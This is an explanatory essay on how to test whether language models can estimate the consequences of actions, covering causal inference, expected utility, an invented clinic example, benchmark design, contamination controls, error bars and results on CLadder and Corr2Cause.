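# Testing whether language models can reason about the consequences of actions

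## What a model must do to estimate the consequences of an action

A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. People use these models to answer questions and, increasingly, to act on their behalf, for instance by writing and running software or recommending a treatment. Both uses depend on estimating what would change if somebody did one thing instead of another. Tests of this ability use ideas from two older fields. Causal inference, a branch of statistics and computer science, supplies methods for working out what causes what. Decision theory, studied by both philosophers and economists, supplies rules for choosing between actions with uncertain results.

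Much of the testing so far has come from research on causal reasoning. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2024) examined 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a model could probably handle many of them by retrieving facts from its training data. The review uses a classification of causal questions whose top type is "quantitatively estimating the consequences of actions". Its example asks what dose to give a patient whose blood pressure previously fell by 40% on certain doses of two medicines. Models of that period handled everyday causal knowledge well, such as what happens to a glass of water balanced on your head when you step sideways, but struggled with questions like the one about dosing. Models have become far more capable since then, but they must still do the same things to answer the dosing question well.

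### Five parts of an estimate

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug must predict how likely the patient is to recover after taking it. If nine in ten patients recover with or without the drug, it doesn't improve their chance of recovery, so the doctor must also compare the predicted result with what would happen otherwise. Attribution comes later, when the patient has taken the drug and recovered and someone wants to know whether the drug was the cause. All of these judgements are uncertain, and the doctor should be able to put a number on the uncertainty, preferably one that matches how often such judgements prove correct. Finally, the doctor has to weigh recovery against the cost and side effects of treatment, and do so consistently across patients unless there is a reason to differ.

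Decision theory combines most of this in one expression, the expected utility of an action *a*:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) u(o)

Here *o* runs over the possible outcomes, u(o) is the value (or utility) of an outcome, and P(o | do(a)) is the probability of that outcome if someone carries out *a*. The expected utility is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The prediction supplies the probabilities, which also express the uncertainty. A model that can only answer "the patient will recover" gives no probability to use in the sum. Valuing the outcomes supplies u(o). To compare two actions, the doctor calculates the sum for each and takes the difference. The usual argument for ranking actions this way relies on axioms about preference, which belong with the tests of choice.

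The formula does not include attribution, because attribution concerns a single past case. It still affects the next decision, since a doctor who credits a drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway will overrate the drug when treating the next patient.

The probability of each outcome has to depend on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who overlooks this. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he doesn't study, even though studying would make him more likely to pass.

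The probabilities also have to reflect what the action causes, which is the reason for the "do". The notation do(T=1) means setting T to 1 from outside, as opposed to observing that T happened to be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case where the two give different answers. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. She can't feel it, but it makes her likely to grab a banana on the way to work and likely to get a migraine. The chance of each is 0.9 on deficient days and 0.1 on other days. A banana is worth 1 unit to her and a migraine is worth −20. Bananas don't cause migraines, but because the deficiency makes both more likely, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. Using those probabilities in the sum gives about −12 for eating a banana and −2.4 for going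 without, which wrongly favors going without. If she simply decides whether to eat one, her chance of a migraine is 0.26 either way. The scores are then −4.2 with the banana and −5.2 without, so she should eat it.

Philosophers still argue about cases like this one. One defense of using ordinary conditional probabilities is that if Cheryl knows she is choosing freely, she will no longer treat her choice as a symptom, and the two calculations will then agree. This defense doesn't apply to a language model that advises Cheryl based on records of her past days.

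*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, by Halpern and Piermont, uses an example about the US central bank that shows how causal beliefs, values and probabilities can vary independently. In its simplified economy, a high interest rate always keeps inflation low, but it lowers employment only when growth is weak. High employment adds 2 points and high inflation subtracts 1. A high rate therefore yields 2 points if growth is strong and 0 if it is weak, while a low rate yields 1 in either case. Two officials who agree on every causal relationship and every value could still make opposite choices if one gives strong growth a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. An observer who saw only their decisions could not tell whether they disagreed about economics, goals or the forecast.

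### Equations, graphs and potential outcomes

To say whether a causal answer is correct, a tester needs an exact description of the situation. This is usually a structural causal model, a set of equations that define how each variable is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines the model to also include a probability distribution over the unobserved factors, which is the source of the randomness.

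The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models illustrates the idea with a gas grill. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks according to the flame, provided it is on the grill. With the knob at 3 and everything else in order, the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with "flame = 1", keep the other equations and solve again. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on a variable can change only its effects. By contrast, someone who observed a low flame on the working grill would infer that the knob was on low.

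The procedure assumes that the remaining equations stay unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) point out in *Causal Inference* that this can fail in practice, because giving a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer holds.

A causal graph keeps less of the information. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The grill's graph has arrows from knob to gas level, from gas level to flame and from flame to meat, along with arrows from the connection, the igniter and the placing of the meat. It doesn't show how strong an effect is or what form it takes. The graph's main assumptions are its missing arrows, each of which means that one variable has no direct effect on another.

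Statisticians often write the same ideas in terms of potential outcomes. For a treatment T that a person either gets (1) or doesn't (0), Y(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. In a structural causal model, Y(1) is what the equations yield for that person when T is set to 1. The effect on the individual is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers can often estimate the average of that difference over many people, for example by assigning treatment at random. Using this notation requires assuming that the treatment is one definite thing and that one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's outcomes. As Wang and colleagues note, vaccines violate the second assumption, because a person's risk of infection depends on whether their neighbours are vaccinated.

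### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, and most tests of language models follow this scheme or a similar one. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* has plain examples.

- **Association:** what does a symptom tell me about a disease?
- **Intervention:** if I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
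- **Counterfactual:** was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?

A counterfactual, in this sense, is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different, given what did happen. Someone with a full structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question, but someone with only the answers at one level generally can't work out the answers at the next. A shop's sales records can show that people who buy toothpaste often buy floss, but not what will happen if the shop doubles its prices, since customers may behave differently at the new prices. Similarly, an experiment on a drug can't show how each person who took it would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and withhold the drug.

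An action can have the opposite effect from the one an association suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. The drug helps the quarter of the population with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. Survival was higher among patients who took the drug mostly because doctors in the example prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have.

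Experiments also cannot always show what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two models in which a coin flip decides who gets treated. In the first, treatment does nothing, and half the patients recover regardless. In the second, half the patients recover only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Both models give a 50% recovery rate with or without treatment, so no trial, however large, can distinguish them. But if a treated patient dies, that patient would have died anyway in the first model and would certainly have survived without treatment in the second.

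The same distinction applies to a bet. Suppose someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Wang and colleagues explain that, before the flip, your choice of side made no difference to your chance of winning. Given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. A model that answers "no difference" to both questions, or "$10,000" to both, has confused the levels.

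These cases are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in what they call the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that the facts at a lower level determine everything at a higher one. There are exceptions, such as a system in which Y always copies X. Causal inference from observations is still possible, but it requires assumptions, which are often stated as a causal graph. Identification is the step of showing that a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under those assumptions. A test question that supplies only observed frequencies and asks for the effect of an action may therefore have no single correct answer, in which case marking a model wrong on it does not show that the model reasons badly.

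### The clinic example

The clinic in the example below and its numbers are invented, and the numbers stay the same each time the example is used. All the patients have the same illness, in either a mild or a severe form. Doctors see the severity of each case before deciding whether to treat it, and they treat severe patients much more often than mild ones.

| | Mild patients | Severe patients |
|---|---|---|
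| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of receiving treatment | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of recovery if treated | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Probability of recovery if untreated | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A recovery is worth 100 points and failing to recover is worth 0. Treatment costs 10 points whether or not it works.

The causal graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. Nothing else influences both who gets treated and who recovers. Under this assumption, the recovery rates in the table hold for patients of a given severity whether the doctors chose the treatment as usual or someone imposed it from outside. The treated and untreated groups as a whole are still not comparable, because most of the treated patients are severe cases and most of the untreated are mild.

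In the table, half of severe patients recover with treatment and three in ten without it, but these rates do not determine how many patients the treatment helps or how many, if any, it harms. The table alone therefore gives only a range for the probability that a particular severe patient who took the treatment and recovered would have recovered without it. A more precise answer requires more information.

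### Why one overall score is not enough

A tester who gives a language model these numbers learns more by asking a separate question about each part of the estimate than by asking only whether the clinic should treat everyone or no one. A wrong answer to that single question could come from any of several mistakes. A right answer could also come from mistakes, because a model that always recommends treatment will sometimes be correct and two errors can cancel.

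| Part | A question about the clinic | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect | What share of patients would recover if the clinic treated everyone? | Giving the recovery rate among the patients it usually treats |
| Comparing with the alternative | How much higher or lower is that than if it treated no one? | Reporting the recovery rate under treatment as if all of it were gain |
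| Attributing the outcome | A severe patient took the treatment and recovered. Was the treatment the cause? | Crediting the treatment with every recovery that follows it |
| Stating uncertainty | How probable is recovery for the next severe patient treated? | Near-certainty where the rate is one half |
| Valuing outcomes | Is one recovery worth the cost of five treatments? | An answer that changes with the wording |

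Averaging over the questions hides which kinds a model gets wrong. A model that gets every prediction right and every attribution wrong can have the same average as one with the opposite pattern, though only the first could help plan next year's treatments. Real models do perform better on some kinds of question than on others.

Even among causal questions, an average score can hide a decline from the lower levels to the higher ones. *METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about written passages, reports separate scores for finding causal relations (the lowest level), interventions, and counterfactuals (the highest). Models did markedly worse as the level rose, although the scores of those trained to reason at length before answering fell less. People answering the same kinds of question averaged 95.8%, 92.8% and 91.0%, so the higher levels are only slightly harder for them. None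 of the three scores measures how a model values outcomes, so a model could do well on all of them and still give bad advice.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) separates two steps in answering a counterfactual question. The model must first recognize that the question concerns a changed world, then work out what follows in that world. Errors at either step may produce the same wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Scoring only the conclusion is even riskier with open-ended questions, where the model writes out an alternative course of events. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) notes that such a response can sound plausible while drifting from the premise, leaving out the mechanism or reversing cause and effect.

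The direction of an error also matters. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes causal hallucination, where a model asserts a causal link that isn't there, from neglect, where it misses one that is. In the clinic, a model would recommend useless treatments because of the first error and miss useful ones because of the second. Accuracy scores don't distinguish the two. The survey finds limited analysis of such failures and relatively few tests of intervention and counterfactual reasoning.

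More detailed scoring is feasible. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) covered 46 causal tasks and sorted mistakes into 12 types, including calculation errors, misunderstandings and self-contradictions. By their count, earlier evaluations had covered on average only about a tenth of those tasks, typically with one style of prompt and one measure, such as accuracy.

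## Designing a test that isolates one ability

To find out why a model gives a clinic bad advice, a tester can do part of the task for it and see whether its answers improve. The comparison is informative only if the model could not have recalled the answers from its training data and the test has enough questions to show a difference.

### Supplying the correct parts

Substitution means giving the model the correct version of one part of a problem and keeping everything else the same, including the story, question, answer format and model settings. In the clinic example, a tester could supply the causal graph, leaving the model to work out how many patients would recover under each policy. Or the tester could supply those results: 70% would recover if the clinic treated everyone and 55% if it treated no one. The model then only has to weigh 15 extra recoveries per 100 patients against the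 cost of treatment. The extra recoveries are worth an average of 15 points per patient and treatment costs 10, so treating everyone is the better policy. A model that still gets this wrong has trouble with values or arithmetic, whether or not it understands causes.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 such questions, each about a different invented clinic. The model reads about the doctors' habits, the clinic's records and what the patients care about, then chooses between treating everyone and treating no one. It chooses correctly 60% of the time. The tester then adds the correct parts one by one.

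| What the tester supplies | Correct choices | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | |
| Causal graph | 75% | 15 points |
| Graph and probabilities of recovery under each policy | 90% | 15 points |
| Graph, probabilities and values | 98% | 8 points |

The gain from supplying each part depends on the order, so equal gains from the graph and the probabilities don't show that they give the model equal trouble. Suppose the tester starts again and supplies the probabilities first. Accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, and adding the graph leaves it at 90%. The model needs the graph only to work out the probabilities, so the graph can't help once it has them. With other parts, the one supplied later adds more. If a model needs both probabilities and values to choose well, supplying either one alone may do little, and most of the gain will appear when the tester adds the second.

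The remedy is to test the parts in every combination. Two parts need four conditions (neither, each alone, and both), and three parts need eight. The interaction between two parts is the score with both, minus the two scores with one part, plus the score with neither. For the graph and the probabilities, that is 90 − 75 − 90 + 60 = −15 points, and the negative value means that they overlap. The 2% of choices that stay wrong with everything supplied come from something else, such as misreading the question.

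*What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?* (Xu, Li and Ma, 2026) used the four-condition design on a task with pictures. Three models had to find two characters among 16 images and translate their colors and head shapes into code words, using a codebook shown in one of the images. Telling the models what the characters looked like raised accuracy by 54.6 percentage points. Typing out the codebook lowered accuracy by 6 points when it was the only help, but raised it by 2.8 points, to 100%, when the models already had the descriptions. The models could therefore use the code well but had trouble finding and describing the characters.

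A model may also improve because the added text shows it which steps to take. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* by supplying both right and wrong intermediate answers. They split 10 tasks about images and videos into 46 smaller ones and tested 12 models. On the tasks that depended most on reasoning, correct answers to the earlier steps raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%. Wrong answers also slightly improved the scores of 10 of the 12 models on these tasks, so some of the benefit probably came from seeing the steps laid out. A tester who supplies a correct causal graph should therefore also try an incorrect one.

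Scoring each step separately cannot replace this kind of experiment. Hu and colleagues found that supplying the single most useful earlier answer gave 84% of the gain from supplying them all, but this was rarely the answer to the step on which models did worst.

### A four-stage study of counterfactual reasoning

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied substitution to counterfactual questions. It used 11 existing datasets of text, images, mathematical symbols and code, and divided the work of answering into four stages. In one example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied 5 hours a week and scored 78 on an exam, and the question is what the student would have scored with tutoring.

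1. Identify the variables: tutoring, family income, the exam score, and study time, which is a mediator because tutoring affects the score partly through it.
2. Draw the causal graph.
3. Identify what the question changes, which is whether the student had tutoring.
4. Work out the new study time and score, with family income unchanged. In the example they are 9 hours and 85.

At each stage, the models received the correct answers to the earlier stages. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it found. A perfect score is 100.

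The seven models, which included GPT-5, mostly scored above 90 on drawing the graph, and they usually identified what the question changed. They did worse at identifying variables, especially mediators, and worse with images and code than with plain text. GPT-5 scored 87.4 on mediators in a set of short what-if questions but 63.2 in a set about running computer programs. The last stage, working out the final outcome, remained difficult even with the correct graph in the prompt. Across the datasets, GPT-5 scored between 69.4 and 88.0 on the final outcome, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored between 39.2 and 63.5.

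These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the pattern across stages matters more than the scores. The pattern also needs careful interpretation. The graphs all follow one template, so a model that knows which variable is the mediator and which is the outcome can draw the arrows by rule. High scores at that stage therefore don't show that a model could work out an unfamiliar causal structure. Some low scores on mediators may also come from a narrow answer key. In one item, a runner collapses during a marathon. The expected mediator is dehydration, and "overexertion" counts as an error, though many readers would accept it.

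Shuai Yang and colleagues then tried to improve performance on the weak stages. They used specialized tools to pick out names, objects and pieces of code, which helped models identify the variables stated in the question. They also prompted models to reason step by step, which helped with mediators and outcomes. On four datasets, the tools added about 1 to 4 points to the final outcome score, the prompts 3 to 11, and the two together 5 to 14.

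### Keeping recall from passing as reasoning

Even a carefully divided test fails if the model has already seen the answers. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is hard to rule out because most developers don't publish that data. Testers use four kinds of control, each with a weakness.

| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names | "Severity" becomes "brell" and "treatment" becomes "dosk" | Strange words may make the question harder |
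| Facts contrary to common sense | In this hospital, washing hands spreads infection | The model may assume the premise is a mistake |
| Events after the training cutoff | A trial published last month | Older studies may have made the result easy to guess |
| Reworded pairs | The same clinic, described twice in different words | A model that knows the answer by heart passes both |

Renaming the items in a test can lower a model's score because of how the test is graded, though testers usually read the drop as a sign of memorization. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how software systems behave, and then replaced the names in each task with random strings. The share of correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 28% to 18%. The grading program required exact names that most task descriptions never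 mentioned, and a model could guess some of the original names but not the random ones. When the researchers graded the specifications by how the described system behaved, the drop shrank to about 3 points.

They also trained two copies of an open model on different halves of the tasks, so they knew which tasks each copy had seen. Renaming lowered scores by 4.9 points on tasks the copy had not seen, a drop that losing the benefit of memorization cannot explain. In a second family of models, the drop was 1.3 points. A tester can apply the same logic by renaming brand-new questions along with the old ones, and counting only the extra loss on the old questions as evidence of memorization.

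### The "causal parrots" dispute

In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that models were highly accurate on causal tasks, such as deciding which of two variables causes the other. They also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorized all or much of the Tübingen dataset, a standard collection of cause-and-effect pairs.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argued in *Causal Parrots* that such success comes from repeating causal facts that people have written down. Someone could discover that altitude affects temperature by analyzing measurements from many mountains, but a language model can learn it from an encyclopedia. By the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, observations alone almost never settle causal questions. The researchers explained that models can still answer such questions correctly because their training text already contains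 other people's causal conclusions. They conjectured that a model answers a causal question correctly only when its training data contained the relevant fact.

The paper's tests gave mixed support for its claim. In one, models read that A causes B, B causes C and so on, then answered whether an early item causes a later one. GPT-3 got 45% of these questions right and GPT-4 got all of them right. An early version of the paper was online before GPT-4's training, so GPT-4 may have seen the questions. Another six questions were about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none right and GPT-4 got all six. Recall of a particular causal fact does not easily explain GPT-4's score, since nobody had written about what causes Blaong. GPT-4 could still have learned from ordinary text how to follow a chain of causes, but learning a general rule and applying it to new cases is a large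 part of what people mean by reasoning.

Later work has cast doubt on high scores on the older benchmarks. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave models the name of a well-known causal graph and asked them to list its variables. The F1 score without further hints was 0.75 out of 1 for "Asia", a small graph that researchers have used since the 1990s. It was 0 for four graphs that experts had published after the models' training cutoff. One method of building graphs with a language model scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Novelty may not explain the whole gap, because the experts who drew the Alzheimer's graph disagreed about many of its arrows.

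Removing meaningful variable names can also lower scores sharply. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced the names in the Asia graph with those of random animals, colors or atoms, and the score of one model-based method fell from 0.86 to 0.46. This drop doesn't prove that the method relied on memorized graphs, because someone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer would also do worse if "smoking" were renamed "heron".

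Several studies have tried to separate general knowledge from memory of specific benchmarks. *DMCD* (2026), which uses a model to draft a causal graph from descriptions of the variables, replaced the variables' names with neutral labels and thoroughly reworded the descriptions. It found no evidence that memorized graphs accounted for its results. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) found that attaching descriptions to the wrong variables hurt accuracy far more than hiding the benchmark's name. In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), models could recall few of the variable names in five of six benchmarks. These results don't rule out earlier exposure to the benchmarks, but together they suggest that current models draw mainly on what the variables mean.

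Whether recall is good enough depends on the purpose of the test. A model can give good advice about aspirin by recalling what is known about it. But to judge a new drug or an unusual policy, a model needs to combine facts it has never seen together, and only new or invented cases can test that. Training also affects this ability. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) found that a model trained only on questions with meaningful variable names did markedly worse on causal tests than one whose training also included random symbols.

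### Criteria for a causal benchmark

In a 2024 review, Linying Yang and colleagues propose four criteria that a causal benchmark should ideally meet, though they don't insist on all four.

- **Causal:** the questions concern interventions or counterfactuals, and correlations alone can't answer them.
- **Open-ended:** the model produces its own answer instead of picking from a list.
- **Scalable:** the tester can add factors gradually while keeping the same causal structure.
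- **Non-retrievable:** the setting is fictional or uninformative, so the model can't look the answer up in memory.

Meeting one criterion can make it harder to meet another or make the test less realistic. Removing all real-world content prevents a model from retrieving the answers, but it may leave an algebra puzzle that most people would also fail. The reviewers make this complaint about Corr2Cause, a benchmark whose questions are about letters and statistical independence. CLadder, which they considered the most advanced benchmark at the time, puts similar problems into everyday stories and asks the model to imagine a self-contained world. They point out that a model may not follow that instruction. In *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?*, Shrestha, Malberg and Groh compared models' performance on CLadder's sensible, nonsensical and contrary-to-common-sense stories. A model that follows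 the instruction should do equally well on all three kinds.

The review also found faults that no contamination control would fix. In many stories the cause comes first, so a model can answer from the order of events. Some questions are ambiguous. If A causes B and B causes C, the answer to "Does A cause C?" depends on whether indirect causes count. One item asks what happened after a man analyzed some soil, and the choices are that he discovered many different elements or that "He did it."

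### Answer format and chance

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a model can guess or pick the option whose wording best matches the question. Open-ended answers prevent both but are harder to grade. For many causal questions, asking for a number is a good compromise. If a question asks what share of patients would recover under a policy, a guess will rarely be right and a simple program can check the answer.

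Even a small formatting rule can distort a score. In the picture task, Xu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked a final line in the requested form. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the typed codebook alone, the share of its responses with that line fell from 88.9% to 50%. The researchers also scored the content separately, and found that most of the apparent harm from the codebook came from missing lines.

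Scores on multiple-choice tests should be compared with chance. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. The 60% in the invented example corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers, and 75% to knowing half. When the correct answers are unbalanced, a model can score above 50% by always giving the same answer. Always saying "yes" would score 75% on the chain questions in *Causal Parrots*, and two of the models nearly did this with some prompts. Testers should balance the answers and report what a constant answer would score. They should also separate yes/no questions about whether an effect exists from questions about its direction, since scores on the two can differ widely.

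### How many questions

A score on a sample of questions only estimates how the model would do on all questions of that kind. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. At 75% accuracy, the interval extends 13.4 points each way with 40 questions and 2.7 points with 1,000. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

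*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows with simulated data that the formula is unreliable for small tests. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though no mistake were possible. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, or a Bayesian equivalent.

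| Correct answers | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 62% to 88% | 60% to 86% |
| 750 of 1,000 | 72% to 78% | 72% to 78% |
| 40 of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

With only 40 questions, the hypothetical tester might not have noticed that the causal graph helped. If the scores of 60% and 75% are treated as two separate samples, they differ by 15 points with a margin of error of 20, so the difference could be due to chance. But both versions use the same questions, so the tester can compare the two results on each question, as Miller advises for comparing two models. If the graph corrects six answers and spoils none, the margin of error falls to about 11 points, which is smaller than the improvement.

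Related questions give less information than independent ones. Ten questions about each of 100 clinics make 1,000 questions, but if a model tends to get all ten right or all ten wrong for a clinic, the test gives little more information than 100 independent questions, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy approaches 8.5 points. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

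### Repeated runs and model judges

Models often answer the same question differently on different runs, and averaging several runs per question reduces this noise. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. In that example, two runs per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third compared with one run, and four runs cut it by half. More runs can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If a test has 40 questions and each is run five times, the error bar has to be calculated from the 40 averages, not the 200 answers. Miller also advises against making the model less random to get steadier scores, since that changes the behavior being tested. The separate answers are worth keeping because an average can hide how much they vary between runs.

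Older benchmarks often graded free-text answers by counting the words they shared with a reference answer, which penalizes correct explanations that use different words. Many testers now use another language model as the judge. Hu and colleagues limited the judge's role by designing 43 of their 46 small tasks to have answers that a program could check. They used Gemini 3.6 Flash to judge the other three tasks and any answers in the wrong format. For counterfactual stories, testers can also convert the text into a causal graph and score the graph.

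A judge's mistakes can bias a comparison between models as well as add noise. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time will score 65%, and one that is right 90% of the time will score 87.5%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. If the judge is more lenient toward one model's style of writing, that leniency can reverse the ranking. People who know the subject should grade a random sample of the same answers, without seeing the judge's verdicts, to estimate its error rates. The sample should include plenty of fluent but wrong answers, and the estimates need error bars.

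## Testing intervention questions that have a computable answer

One intervention question about the clinic is how many of its patients would recover if it treated them all. If the tester has invented the situation, a short program can calculate the answer, so nobody has to run an experiment or consult an expert to grade the test. Good models now answer most standard questions of this kind correctly. Researchers disagree about how much that proves, because an invented question, unlike most real decisions, usually comes with all the information a model needs.

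### Generating the questions and the answer key

A test writer starts with a causal graph, usually a small one with a known difficulty, such as a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. The writer then gives each variable a probability for every combination of values its direct causes can take. The clinic's graph has three yes/no variables and needs seven numbers: one for the share of severe cases, two for how often doctors treat each kind of patient, and four for how often each kind recovers with and without treatment. Drawing the seven numbers at random produces a new clinic each time.

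A program then calculates the answer from the graph and the numbers. It can also estimate the answer by simulating many patients, treating all of them regardless of severity, and counting the recoveries. Finally, a template turns the graph and the numbers into a story. The same template works with real or made-up words, so the writer can produce sensible and nonsensical versions of a question that have the same answer.

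The numbers included in the story determine what a question tests. A model given all seven numbers only has to choose the right calculation and carry it out. If the story gives only the recovery rates of the treated and untreated patients, the correct response is that there isn't enough information to answer the question.

### Adjusting for severity in the clinic

The clinic's doctors treat 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones. Since the two groups are the same size, four in five treated patients are severe and four in five untreated patients are mild. The recovery rates are therefore:

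- **Treated patients:** 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58
- **Untreated patients:** 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

Treated patients recover less often overall, even though treatment improves the chances of recovery in both mild and severe cases. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because severity is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who gets treated and who recovers.

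S stands for severity, T for treatment and R for recovery. Deriving what would happen if the clinic treated everyone takes three steps.

1. Split the patients by severity: P(R=1 | do(T=1)) = Σₛ P(R=1 | do(T=1), S=s) P(S=s | do(T=1)).
2. Treatment doesn't affect severity, so treating everyone leaves the mix of patients unchanged, and P(S=s | do(T=1)) = P(S=s).
3. Among patients of the same severity, nothing else influences both treatment and recovery. The patients whom doctors chose to treat therefore show how all patients of that severity would do with treatment, and P(R=1 | do(T=1), S=s) = P(R=1 | T=1, S=s).

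Putting these together gives the adjustment formula:

P(R=1 | do(T=1)) = Σₛ P(R=1 | T=1, S=s) P(S=s)

- **Treating everyone:** 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70
- **Treating no one:** 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The two calculations differ only in how they weight the recovery rates for mild and severe patients. The first pair of results uses the proportions of mild and severe cases among the treated (or untreated) patients, and the second uses the proportions among all patients. A model that answers 0.58 to the question about treating everyone has mistaken an association for the effect of an action because of confounding. Its answer would imply that treatment lowers the recovery rate by 12 points and that the clinic should stop, when treatment actually raises the rate by 15 points.

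The formula can't be used if the doctors treated every severe patient, because the records would then contain no untreated severe patients from which to calculate the 0.3. Adjusting for more variables can also make the estimate worse. If the treatment worked by bringing down a fever, comparing only patients with the same temperature would hide part of the benefit.

The clinic makes a good yes/no question because the association and the effect point in opposite directions. If they pointed the same way, a model that ignored severity would still correctly answer that treatment helps.

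### CLadder and Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues released CLadder, a set of about 10,000 questions, in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question has a causal graph of yes/no variables, a query about it, a program that calculates the answer, and a template that puts the problem into words. The questions cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that GPT-4 originally got 70.4% of them right when prompted to reason step by step, and that newer reasoning models scored around 90% on a sample of 100.

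Corr2Cause, by an overlapping group in the same year, instead describes which variables correlate and asks what causes what. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (2026) explains that the aim is to separate inference from remembered facts. Suppose A and C each correlate with B but not with each other. If there are no hidden causes, A and C must both cause B, because if B caused both of them, or lay on a causal chain between them, A and C would normally correlate too. The 17 models in the original study did little better than chance. Further training raised their scores, but the gains shrank when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

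The most thorough recent results are for CLadder. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's generator to write 9,866 new questions. The table shows accuracy overall and on two types of question.

| System | All questions | Average effect of an action | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | 74.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023 version) | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% |
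| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100% |

Whether the content was familiar made little difference to GPT-5.5's accuracy. With reasoning, the model scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on the original CLadder sets, including those with made-up words and those that contradict common sense.

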